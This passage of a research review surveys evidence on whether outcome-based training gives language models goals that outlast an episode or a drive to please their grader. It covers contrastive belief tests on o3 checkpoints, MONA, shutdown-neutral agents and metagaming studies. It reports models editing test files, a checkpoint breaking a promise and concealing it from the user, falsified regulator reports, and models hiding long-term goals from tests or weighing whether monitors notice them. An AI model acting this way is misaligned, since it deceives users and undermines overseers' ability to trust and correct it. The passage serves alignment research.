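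Each policy in this game was very simple, so the experiment shows what a training method can reward rather than what a language model would learn from it. AI companies also select outside individual training runs, by comparing models and training methods and keeping the ones that work. Carlsmith expects this selection to exert much weaker pressure than the training updates.

### Three predictions

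At least three predictions about what happens beyond the boundary are consistent with the same rewards:

- The agent learns to stop caring at the end of the episode. Longer episodes would then extend its temporal reach to the new end and no further.
- The agent learns a goal with no time limit, such as "make this program work". Short episodes could produce such a goal too, so lengthening them might change little.
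- The agent learns habits with no temporal reach. It might save its work regularly because that helped in training, without representing any future in which it needs the saved copy.

Longer episodes make it even harder to work out which steps helped, so they don't necessarily favor foresight over habits. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to actions, notes that the strategy an agent chooses in its first turn may have effects that appear only many turns later. The survey cites a study in which agents with little feedback fell into repeating safe actions, but cautions that this failure was observed in one study and is not a general law.

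### Arguments about goals that outlast the episode

Carlsmith's simplest argument for expecting unlimited goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem might have the goal that someone solves it, and still have that goal after the five minutes are up.

Carlsmith's main objection is that training penalizes a goal that extends beyond the episode whenever pursuing it lowers reward. A model that spent a five-minute episode writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century would fail. But this pressure exists only if the model gets chances during training to give up reward for the goal, and takes them. Ordinary coding tasks probably offer very few such chances.

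A goal can also expire without having an explicit time limit. If a model's goal is to reply honestly, it has nothing left to achieve once it has replied. Whether a goal outlasts the episode therefore depends on whether it concerns the agent's own conduct or the state of the world. Outcome-based training grades results, so it may favor goals about the world, although a goal of passing the tests would also expire once they had run.

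A model might also measure time in steps rather than by the calendar. An episode ends at a moment in calendar time, but the model might learn a goal that covers, say, 100 clicks, which could be spread over a year in deployment. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. It could stretch a goal over more calendar time, but the goal would still end after 100 clicks.

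A model might also develop a goal with no time limit through reflection, if it reorganized its habits around a single such goal. Evolution never selected people for caring about the distant future, yet some come to care about it by thinking about ethics. Carlsmith is wary of predicting that models will do the same, because many people never reflect on their goals in this way, difficult work doesn't seem to require it, and people who do reflect often choose short-term goals. Carlsmith also worries that AI safety researchers who care about the far future may overestimate how naturally other minds would come to share that concern.

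Finally, training might lengthen a model's goal because a longer-term goal raises the reward. A model with a long-term goal could have a reason to score well now, so that its developers don't change the goal. But each update makes only a tiny change. Extending a model's curiosity slightly further into the future, for example, wouldn't yet give it a reason to score well, so the reward wouldn't rise. Carlsmith doesn't rule this path out, because networks have so many parameters that our intuitions about which gradual changes are possible may be wrong.

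Developers could try to prevent goals with no time limit by offering a model chances to give up reward now for a gain after the episode, then penalizing it when it accepts. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about doing this before a model understands that it is in training. A model that already understands this could refuse the trade to protect its long-term goal, and it would then behave like a model whose goals don't extend past the episode.

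The length of an episode also matters if an agent cares only about reward within it. If an AI takeover would take at least six months, an agent with shorter episodes would have no reason to help with one, and might report other agents planning it if that earned reward. Longer episodes weaken this protection. Carlsmith also warns developers against editing the rewards for past episodes, because a model might learn to care that nobody ever changes its recorded reward, which would give it a reason to keep power indefinitely.

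### This action, this episode or later influence

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from January 2026, considers agents that directly pursue success under the selection that shaped them. It distinguishes three main kinds by what they want:

- A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for the action it is taking now.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode.
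- A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the model that the company ends up using, even if that means giving up reward now.

When the only reward comes at the end, every action has the same return as the whole episode, so an agent that seeks return on each action behaves like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two behave differently when actions are scored separately. Suppose an agent writes tests, gets a score for their quality, and then writes code that has to pass them. If training credits the test-writing only with the quality score, an agent that seeks return on each action will write good tests, while one that seeks reward on the episode may write easy tests so that its code passes.

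Unlike a reward-on-the-episode seeker, an influence-seeker gives up reward for something after the episode. Redwood Research suggests telling the two apart with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an agent full control of its own training in a sealed environment. The agent would understand that misbehaving there might stop the company from deploying it. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the reward anyway, while an influence-seeker should decline. An agent that doesn't trust the offer might also decline, so declining doesn't prove that an agent has long-term aims.

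Redwood Research also doubts that short-term goals would stay short-term. If an agent had a strong desire for reward now and a weak desire for something in the distant future, only the long-term desire would give it much reason to influence what it wants next week. Redwood's later post *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that an ambitious goal might arise during deployment, by chance or from an especially ambitious task, and might need to arise only once if shared memory can spread it. These are arguments rather than findings, but if they are right, an agent in deployment could pursue goals further ahead than any its training episodes rewarded.

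### Changing how far rewards reach back

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which updates each action using only its immediate reward. That reward can include an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, but not the actual later results. The main experiments compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same rewards and differed only in which actions got credit for them.

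In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them, and each step received a score. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with both scores, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the second step easy. A myopic version, which credited each step only with its own score, earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The model therefore learned to set up a later reward only when the earlier step was credited with it.

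The researchers varied this distance more finely in a small grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would end the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent could collect two rewards by blocking the camera with a second box and then pushing both boxes in. It did the task as intended when the training horizon was short enough, but blocked the camera when the horizon was longer. This is the clearest evidence that a longer training horizon can make an agent prepare for more distant rewards. But the agent came from an algorithm that calculates the best policy directly, so it would block the camera whenever the horizon made that worthwhile, while a language model might not. Every reward also arrived before the episode ended.

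Myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic agent either. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of pretrained models, which are trained to predict the next token but write coherent paragraphs.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent's actions credit for success on later attempts at the same task. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had up to three attempts and wrote notes for itself after each failure. A second discount factor set how much success on a later attempt counted toward the return of actions in earlier attempts.

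Suppose an agent has three attempts to win once. If it always tries to win, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it spends the first attempt exploring, it is sure to win on the second. With a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt, always trying to win has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.36 = 0.70, and exploring first has a value of 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 0.83 and 0.9, so exploring first becomes the better choice.

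Jiang and colleagues used 0.6 in their main experiments and gave both methods the same number of attempts for each update. The table compares their method with the best ordinary one:

| Task | First attempt, ordinary | First attempt, extended credit | Within three attempts, ordinary | Within three attempts, extended credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
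| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In two of the three tasks, the agent with extended credit did worse at first and much better by the third attempt. It seems to have given up early success for later gains, but the pattern could also arise because it had fewer first attempts to practice on and more practice using its notes. The reward covered only those three attempts, and the experiment didn't test whether the agent would give up anything to do better on a fourth, unrewarded attempt.

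An agent can also appear to invest in later episodes when training gave it no credit for the rewards in them. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small Llama model to choose among three slot machines whose odds stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. When they removed all credit for later episodes, the model still explored and performed about as well. They suggest that it was sampling from its guesses about which machine was best, which produces exploration without any plan to use the information. Credit for later episodes did seem to matter in a grid task that required several moves, where it raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect.

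### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Some researchers have tried to control one aspect of how far ahead an agent's goals reach, which is how much it cares about how long it keeps running. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent would rather collect four coins than three in ten steps, but would have no preference between running for ten steps and running for twenty. It would therefore have no reason to resist shutdown in order to run longer.

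Their reward function scores an agent on how well it does for the episode length it chose, and gives less reward for repeating the same length. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. They learned to collect coins effectively while choosing between episode lengths nearly at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues later applied the same idea to agents based on deep neural networks.

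This suggests that designers can shape an agent's preferences about how long it runs by choosing the right reward. It doesn't show what happens when they only lengthen the episode. An agent with no preference about how long it runs could still care about what happens after it stops.

### Experiments that vary length

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) comes closest to varying episode length in outcome-based training of a language model. The researchers trained web-browsing agents on their own successful attempts, with different limits on the number of steps. Agents trained with a short limit often stopped early in later tests, even when allowed many more steps. They seem to have learned a habit of finishing quickly. Agents trained with a limit of 20 steps learned more slowly but did better on complex sites that required exploration. The agents also differed in their training data, because the shorter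 limit produced fewer and shorter successful attempts to learn from.

Dang, Just and Jia varied length more systematically in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (October 2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate a stronger model's work, cutting each example off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The shortest examples produced agents that gave up too soon. Training on 16,000-token examples instead of 12,000-token ones produced almost the same number of successful attempts (110 compared with 111), but those attempts took an average of 12.7 rounds instead of 10.8. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence. The finding concerns persistence within a task, and it comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Compute also differed, with training time rising from 10 hours for the shortest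 examples to 51 for the longest.

*KLong* (2026) used reinforcement learning and raised the time limit in stages, because a full task could take more than 12 hours. But the longer episodes always came later in training, so we can't separate the effect of longer episodes from the effect of more training.

### The missing experiment

No published study isolates the effect of episode length on temporal reach. An experiment that did so could work like this:

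1. Build a simulated job, such as running a small web service, that earns some reward at every step and continues indefinitely.
2. Make three copies of one checkpoint and train each for a million steps. Divide these into 100,000 episodes of 10 steps for one copy, 10,000 episodes of 100 steps for another, and 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps for the last. This keeps the compute and the number of rewards equal.
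3. Let the service carry on from one episode to the next, but give actions no credit for rewards in later episodes. Use a plain policy-gradient method with no outer selection, since the results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that other methods could reward cooperation between episodes.
4. Tell each agent when the current episode will end, then offer it trades, such as giving up 1 point now for 5 points later. Vary the delay so that some gains arrive just before the end and others just after.
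5. Offer the same trades to the original checkpoint, to find out which preferences existed before this training.

The three predictions imply different results:

| What the agent learned | Gain before the end | Gain after the end | Effect of longer training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop caring at the end | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts longer delays, up to the new end |
| A goal with no time limit | Accepts | Accepts | Little change |
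| Habits with no temporal reach | Depends on familiar cues | Depends on familiar cues | Changes mainly in situations like those in training |

The researchers should also tell the agent trained on 10-step episodes that its current episode will last 1,000 steps. If it still refuses a gain 500 steps away, it has probably learned to care about a fixed number of steps rather than the whole episode, however long it is. The early stopping in *Thinking vs. Doing* makes this plausible. The prompt shouldn't ask the agent to look after the service in the long run, because the agent might then accept a late gain only to follow instructions.

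A capable model might refuse every late gain to hide a long-term goal, so the experiment would be easier to interpret with small models or early checkpoints. For models that understand their training, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests changing what a model believes about its graders' power. The list comes from the researchers who used contrastive beliefs to measure reward-seeking, and their existing results fit both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it for some later purpose. If a model tried to please its graders only when it believed they could affect its ability to reach a long-term goal, this would be evidence that it was pursuing something beyond the episode.

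## Whether models serve their grader across different tasks

A high score is the most obvious goal that an agent could carry from one task to the next, because every training episode has a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this goal at four points in the training of OpenAI's o3. Their results seem to be the most direct evidence so far on whether a model in a large training run pursues the same goal across tasks.

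### Why success doesn't reveal the target

A model that aims to do what its developers want and one that aims only for a high score behave the same way on every task where the grader rewards what the developers want, so we can't tell them apart by their success on those tasks.

Developers can often correct an unwanted shortcut by adding training examples where it fails. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognize which hospital took them. Its developers could have added more X-rays of healthy patients from the hospitals where pneumonia was most common. This kind of fix doesn't work on a model that aims for a high score, because no training example can penalize a model for correctly guessing what the grader will reward.

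If the two models learned that the grader had started to reward something their developers didn't want, only the model that pursues a high score would start doing it. The researchers therefore measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

The easiest way to change those beliefs is to put a claim in the prompt. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of o3 answered 4. But capable models often recognize such prompts as tests. When GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between a grader and a user, it treated it as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. It might have been loyal to the user, or guessed that the real grader would reward loyalty. Such prompts also barely distinguished the two o3 checkpoints the researchers tested, which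 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% and 42% of transcripts.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The researchers instead changed the models' beliefs through further training, on documents about a fictional world. The method goes like this:

1. Write a description of a world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in one line of the programming language Python.
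2. Have a language model expand the description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals.
3. Do the same for a rival authority with the opposite preference. For example, users might prefer for-loops, which build the same list over several lines.
4. Train a copy of the model to predict the text of both sets of documents, as in pretraining.
5. Train another copy, starting from the same checkpoint, on documents in which the grader prefers for-loops and users prefer comprehensions.
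6. Give both copies the same coding tasks, and count how often each writes comprehensions.

The researchers compared the grader's influence with that of the worldwide community of people who use AI to write code, OpenAI's leadership (representing the developer), and a set of made-up European laws, including a "Digital Code Clarity Act". They expected the laws to have little influence and included them as a baseline.

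They also repeated the method with single or double quotation marks, and with code that catches an error or stops when one occurs. None of these choices is right or wrong in general, so a model has little reason to change its style except to suit someone's preference. The documents described only what each authority preferred. If they had described AI models writing comprehensions, a copy might have imitated those models.

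In early trials, models could state the new facts when asked but often didn't use them while coding. The researchers therefore dropped two precautions that earlier researchers had added to the standard recipe to stop models from bringing up implanted facts where they weren't relevant. Dropping them might have made the facts easier to recognize as implants, but a search of the transcripts found no clear case of a model doubting the facts.

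Each copy has to learn about two authorities because a simpler version of the test failed. The researchers first used documents to teach models the preference of one authority at a time. In models they had trained to please a known authority, behavior changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

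The researchers call this belief transfer. It would also confound a test of the grader alone, because a model that wanted only to help users might reasonably assume that users like whatever graders reward. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences rules out that assumption.

### The log-odds gap

Suppose the two copies behave like this:

| What the copy learned | Share of programs with comprehensions |
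|---|---|
| Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | 80% |
| Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | 40% |

The difference of 40 percentage points favors the grader. Any general taste for comprehensions cancels out, because both copies started with it.

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing different habits, though. A model that already uses double quotation marks 95% of the time can increase its use by only five points, however much it wants to please someone. The researchers therefore compare log-odds. The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 – p), and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds. If R is the share of programs with the feature f, the log-odds gap is

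Δ_f = logit R(grader prefers f, rival prefers the opposite) – logit R(grader prefers the opposite, rival prefers f).

In the example, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.4 / 0.6) = 1.79. A four-point change gives a gap of 1.65 when it is from 95% to 99%, but only 0.16 when it is from 50% to 54%.

The logarithm would be infinite if a feature appeared in none or all of the programs, so the researchers add one imaginary program with the feature and one without it. A feature that never appears in 300 programs then counts as appearing in 1 of 302. Gaps for very rare features still depend on only a few programs, so they are much less certain.

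A gap of zero has two possible meanings. The model might ignore both authorities, or it might give them equal weight.

### Models with known loyalties

To check the method on models whose aims they already knew, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to serve either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act on behalf of that authority in workspaces where serving each of the three required different actions. They kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to present pleasing that authority as its own aim, and trained it on the result.

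The test identified the right authority for the version loyal to the grader and the version loyal to the leadership on all four sets of coding tasks. On short Python problems, for example, the version loyal to the grader favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points in its use of comprehensions. The test was also right about the version loyal to users on those problems, but on the other three sets that version's average gap slightly favored the grader.

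Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to put company policy above users' requests, so it was harder to make loyal to users. The user-loyal version was also the least consistent when asked whom it served, naming users 82% of the time, while the grader-loyal version named the grader 99% of the time and the leadership-loyal version named the leadership 94% of the time. Its gaps had still moved toward users compared with the original model's.

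These explanations are plausible, but this version didn't look poorly trained when tested in the kind of workspace used in its training. In 54 new scenarios there, it did what users wanted 72% of the time, while the other versions served their own authorities 67% and 70% of the time. Its loyalty may not have carried over to unfamiliar settings. If so, the test result may have been accurate, and training a model to serve someone in one setting may not make it serve them everywhere.

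Training on the documents also weakened the loyalties it was meant to reveal. After it, the three versions each served their own authority in only 37% to 46% of the workspace scenarios, though still about three times as often as they served either of the other two. So the method could mislead someone who didn't already know whom a model serves. It should be more reliable for comparing versions of the same model, since the documents and most of their side effects stay the same.

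### Four checkpoints of o3

The o3 checkpoints came from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers made 36 finetuned models, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. They tested each model on 14 sets of coding tasks, with about 300 attempts per set.

Averaged over all 14, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever rival it faced. The gaps between users, the leadership and European law stayed small and changed comparatively little. On the four main sets of tasks, the results for the grader varied:

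| Tasks | Change in the grader's favor from early to late |
|---|---|
| Short Python problems | Clear increase against every rival |
| Coding after promising not to use a certain tool | Clear increase against every rival |
| Coding combined with a moral dilemma | Smaller and mixed |
| Programming exercises done as an agent | Smaller and mixed |

On the last two sets, the gap grew clearly against some rivals but was uncertain or slightly negative against others. This matters especially for agents, because the programming exercises are the closest of the four sets to their ordinary work. The researchers don't know why the trend was weaker on these two sets. The tasks may bring out less reward-seeking, or the models may have recalled the documents less often during them.

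The other ten sets put the model in situations such as deciding whether to falsify a compliance report or switch off a monitor. The researchers measured only the style of the code it wrote, not whether it behaved well. They included these situations partly because they expected ambiguity to make models think more about grading. The average weights all 14 sets equally, so most of it comes from these ten, and it may overstate how much o3 served its grader in everyday coding. But the choice of tasks doesn't explain why the gap grew on the same tasks.

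For each of the grader's rivals, the researchers estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap grew. That figure accounts for random variation in the sampled programs, but not for differences between training runs. To estimate those differences, they trained a smaller model five times with an earlier version of the recipe, on largely overlapping sets of documents. Its use of comprehensions varied by only four to six points. Completely different documents might have produced more variation, and nobody has repeated the o3 run.

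### Other reasons the gap could grow

The flat gaps between the other authorities are less reassuring than they look. Suppose each authority has some pull on the model's style, measured in log-odds. If the grader's pull is g, the rival's pull is d and the model's ordinary taste is b, then the log-odds are b + g – d in one copy and b – g + d in the other. The gap is 2(g – d). Several different changes could double it:

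| | Grader's pull | Pull of each rival | Gap in the grader's favor | Gap between two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model cares more about the grader | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Model cares less about everyone else | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Model absorbs all the documents better | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

All three changes leave the gap between rivals at zero. Højmark and colleagues take the small movement in these gaps as evidence that o3 had not become more responsive to authorities in general. But if the rivals influenced o3 about equally from the start, greater responsiveness would not have opened a gap.

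If the model had come to care less about everyone else, it would still have become more likely to side with the grader in a conflict, so the conclusion would hardly change. It would be a more serious problem if later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, because the model's priorities might then have stayed the same throughout training. Later checkpoints might also reason for longer and so have more chances to recall what they had learned. The researchers examined these and several other explanations separately and concluded that none adequately accounts for the growth.

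A model could also seem more loyal to the grader than it is because it remembers the grader's preferences better than other people's. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones, so it used single quotation marks without choosing between the two authorities. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b directly who preferred what, it was right at least 93% of the time about the grader and at least 78% of the time about everyone else. If this difference in recall grew during training, it could make loyalty to the grader appear to grow too.

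However, some uneven memory may be part of what we want to measure. A model that has learned to think about graders while coding will naturally recall facts about them when it codes. This would count as reward-seeking under the researchers' definition, because the model's beliefs about the grader change what it does.

### Breaking a promise

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also used documents about honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

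Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it, over about 300 attempts:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
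| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the gap is ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21. Reversing the beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint, compared with about 2.1 for the early one.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. The rate changed much more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. One explanation is that the checkpoint already assumed graders care about finished work, which would make sense after long training that rewarded finishing.

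Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint much more honest. The researchers suspect this was because it read so much about honesty, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. The early checkpoint therefore learned something from the documents, which is evidence against the idea that the gap grew only because later checkpoints learned more from them. But it may have learned the general theme without learning who wanted what.

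In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even when the task succeeds. It then reasoned that the unit tests would fail unless it edited the file, so it made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that a model can knowingly side with the grader but not how often this happens.

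In a second test, the model had to falsify reports to a regulator or face bad consequences. Again, the copies' beliefs about the grader made little difference early in training and a large difference later. Together, the tests show that the finding applies to conduct as well as style. They also show that good behavior can depend on a belief about grading, because the copy that kept its promise 91% of the time came from the same checkpoint as the one that broke it 87% of the time.

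### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, which had no part in designing the test, supplied two models that it had trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They were versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files.

On short Python problems, the average gap in favor of the grader, measured by use of comprehensions, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The direction was generally the same on the other coding tasks, with some exceptions for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had separately reported that gpt-oss-120b seemed to internalize the training more, which is consistent with its larger increase.

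This is better evidence of cause than the o3 trend in one respect, because each model can be compared with its unmodified original. The documents also never mentioned editing tests. Learning only that trick wouldn't explain a change in how a model builds lists, so the training seems to have taught something broader. But these models trained on graders they could cheat, so the results don't show that outcome-based training would have the same effect with a grader that was hard to fool.

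Unlike the o3 checkpoints, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had gone through safety training. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the paper, *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader suggested that such training might teach models to put their developers first, but noted that gpt-oss-120b still tended to favor the grader. Safety training may have reduced this tendency, but it evidently didn't remove it.

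### No effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce the result during ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. OpenAI doesn't publish checkpoints of o3, so vigji used an open model from the family described in Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025). Ai2 released these models with their whole training process, including checkpoints from before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear in the Olmo model, and vigji published the code, documents and results.

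Differences in training may explain this. OpenAI probably used far more reinforcement learning, on more varied tasks, than Ai2 did. If a model needs a certain variety of tasks to learn a general strategy rather than habits specific to each task, Olmo 3 may not have had enough.

The stages before reinforcement learning may also matter. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model mentions that it might be in a test. This was rare in pretraining, rose when the model learned from worked examples, collapsed when it trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. It then roughly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning made Olmo 3 more alert to tests, even though it didn't make the model side with its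 grader. Anyone could easily run the same comparison on Olmo 3.1 to see whether the extra three weeks change that.

The test may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training settings extensively to get reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor. Kimi K2.5 had openly learned to cheat, yet its gap grew by only 13 points, which shows how easily the test could miss an effect. A smaller model may also have a vaguer idea of what a grader is, so that documents about one affect it less.

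Training a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader, then running the same test on it, would help decide between these explanations. If the test detected the copy's tendency to please its grader but still found no change caused by ordinary reinforcement learning, the null result would be good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The null result would be only weak evidence about Olmo 3 if the test missed that tendency in the copy.

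Null results will probably become harder to interpret as models improve. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers expected that training on fake documents might stop working on models that are better at examining themselves, or whose knowledge is consistent enough for them to notice a false claim. Such a model might disbelieve the documents and behave just like a model that doesn't care what its grader wants.

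### One target or a habit of coding

The o3 experiments meet the basic requirement for showing a common goal, because the researchers named the goal in advance and it predicted changes in quotation marks, list-building, error handling and honesty. Models with a large gap for one style also tended to have large gaps for the others.

The narrowest version of the heuristic-policy account does not easily explain this result, because a fixed habit like that of the boat in the video game could not respond to a document about what the grader likes. The o3 copies combined a new fact about the grader with an existing tendency to please it, and changed their behavior in ways that training had probably never specifically rewarded.

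But almost all the tasks involved coding, and a broader habit would explain the results just as well. Coding tasks might lead the model to consider what the grader will reward, while other tasks lead it to do something else. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, such as a model that tries to satisfy users in ordinary chat but thinks about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training.

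Evidence from Anthropic is consistent with this. A reader in the LessWrong discussion quotes the company's system card, a safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic looked in the models' activations for signs that they were aware of a grader, and found them concentrated in certain coding environments, especially those where cheating was easy. The signs were weaker in deployment than in training. Suppressing them mainly reduced superficial stylistic habits that graders encourage, and didn't lead to serious misbehavior. A model can be aware of a grader without serving it, but one that seldom shows these signs outside coding is unlikely to be organizing all its behavior around graders.

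The average gap in the grader's favor can also rise without a model's target becoming more uniform. Suppose the gap is 0.5 on each of four kinds of task, and training raises it to 2 on two of them. The average rises from 0.5 to 1.25, but the gap now varies from task to task. The mixed results on the four main sets of o3 tasks look somewhat like this. Outcome-based reinforcement learning seems to have made pleasing the grader a stronger influence on o3 where it already applied, but there is less evidence that the influence spread to new kinds of situation. The same method could test directly whether it spread, for example by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs about how the grader likes medical advice or short stories to be written.

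These experiments hardly test whether a model would keep serving its grader when doing so takes sustained effort. Choosing one kind of quotation mark over another takes no effort, and breaking the promise took a single tool call. A model that does small favors for its grader might stop if they required hours of extra work. The researchers suspect that complex environments generally bring out implanted beliefs less reliably, so this could be difficult to test on long tasks.

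The results are equally weak evidence about whether the model's goals extend beyond the current episode. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3's reasoning recalls that people often found it less worrying because they thought the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". The promise experiment can't confirm that view, because a model that wanted a good score for some later purpose would also have broken the promise.

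It is unclear whether the model is aiming for the reward given in training. The copies served their graders in tests where no reward would follow, though they may not have known this. Meinke, who supervised the project, therefore sometimes prefers the term "grader-sycophancy", because a model may be trying to please whatever oversight it imagines. It might stop trying when the task ends, or continue for as long as it expects someone to be judging it.

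## Other signs of goal pursuit tracked through a training run

Giving copies of o3 opposite beliefs about their grader required 36 finetuned models for each checkpoint. Researchers can also track signs that take less work to measure during a training run, such as how often a model reasons about its grader and what its activations represent while it works on a task.

Checkpoints of one run share a starting point, so any difference between them must come from the training in between or from chance. But that training changes many things at once, and some of those changes can look like stronger goal pursuit.

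A coding agent can mention hidden tests more often simply because it has become more able. It may mention them only once it has something to submit. Suppose it does so in half of the attempts that get that far. If 20% of attempts get that far at an early checkpoint and 80% at a late one, the share of all attempts that mention hidden tests rises from 10% to 40%, even though the rate among attempts that get that far hasn't changed.

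Models also tend to reason for longer as training goes on. If a model mentions its grader once every 10,000 tokens on average at every checkpoint, the chance of at least one mention in n tokens is 1 – e^(–n/10,000). That chance rises from 18% to 55% as attempts grow from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens.

Later checkpoints may also detect more often that they are being tested, and behave better because of it. We could then mistake a fall in misbehavior for a change in the model's goals.

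### Reasoning aloud about graders

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose an action inside it. A model's reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about how the oversight works or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. In one transcript, a model told not to use code for its calculations considered whether anyone could tell if it did, then decided to obey because a monitor might see the code run.

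Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested checkpoints from part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. That share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks. A broader measure that counted all metagaming rose on both the alignment tests and the engineering tasks.

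Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming. In one test, the model records values that exceed a required threshold and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant. The model also got no better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it directly, so it seems to have become more inclined to think about tests. But that check covers only one ability, and the model was presumably also getting better at the tasks.

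In another test, researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the same threshold would block it. Under many different definitions, awareness of the evaluation rose significantly during training only when a high score would block deployment. If the word "evaluation" had triggered this awareness out of habit, it should have risen in both versions. The model was responding to the incentive, although a habit of looking for a catch whenever success seems to have a downside would produce the same result.

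More thinking about graders didn't consistently change what the model did. In one scenario, the model answers a private survey that will decide what powers it gets, then has to give a copy to a safety board that may refuse it those powers. Over training, the model considered more and more possibilities for what the environment might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. We would not expect this if the model were pursuing one fixed result more and more strongly. But a model pursuing a high score would also act inconsistently if its guesses about what would earn one changed each time.

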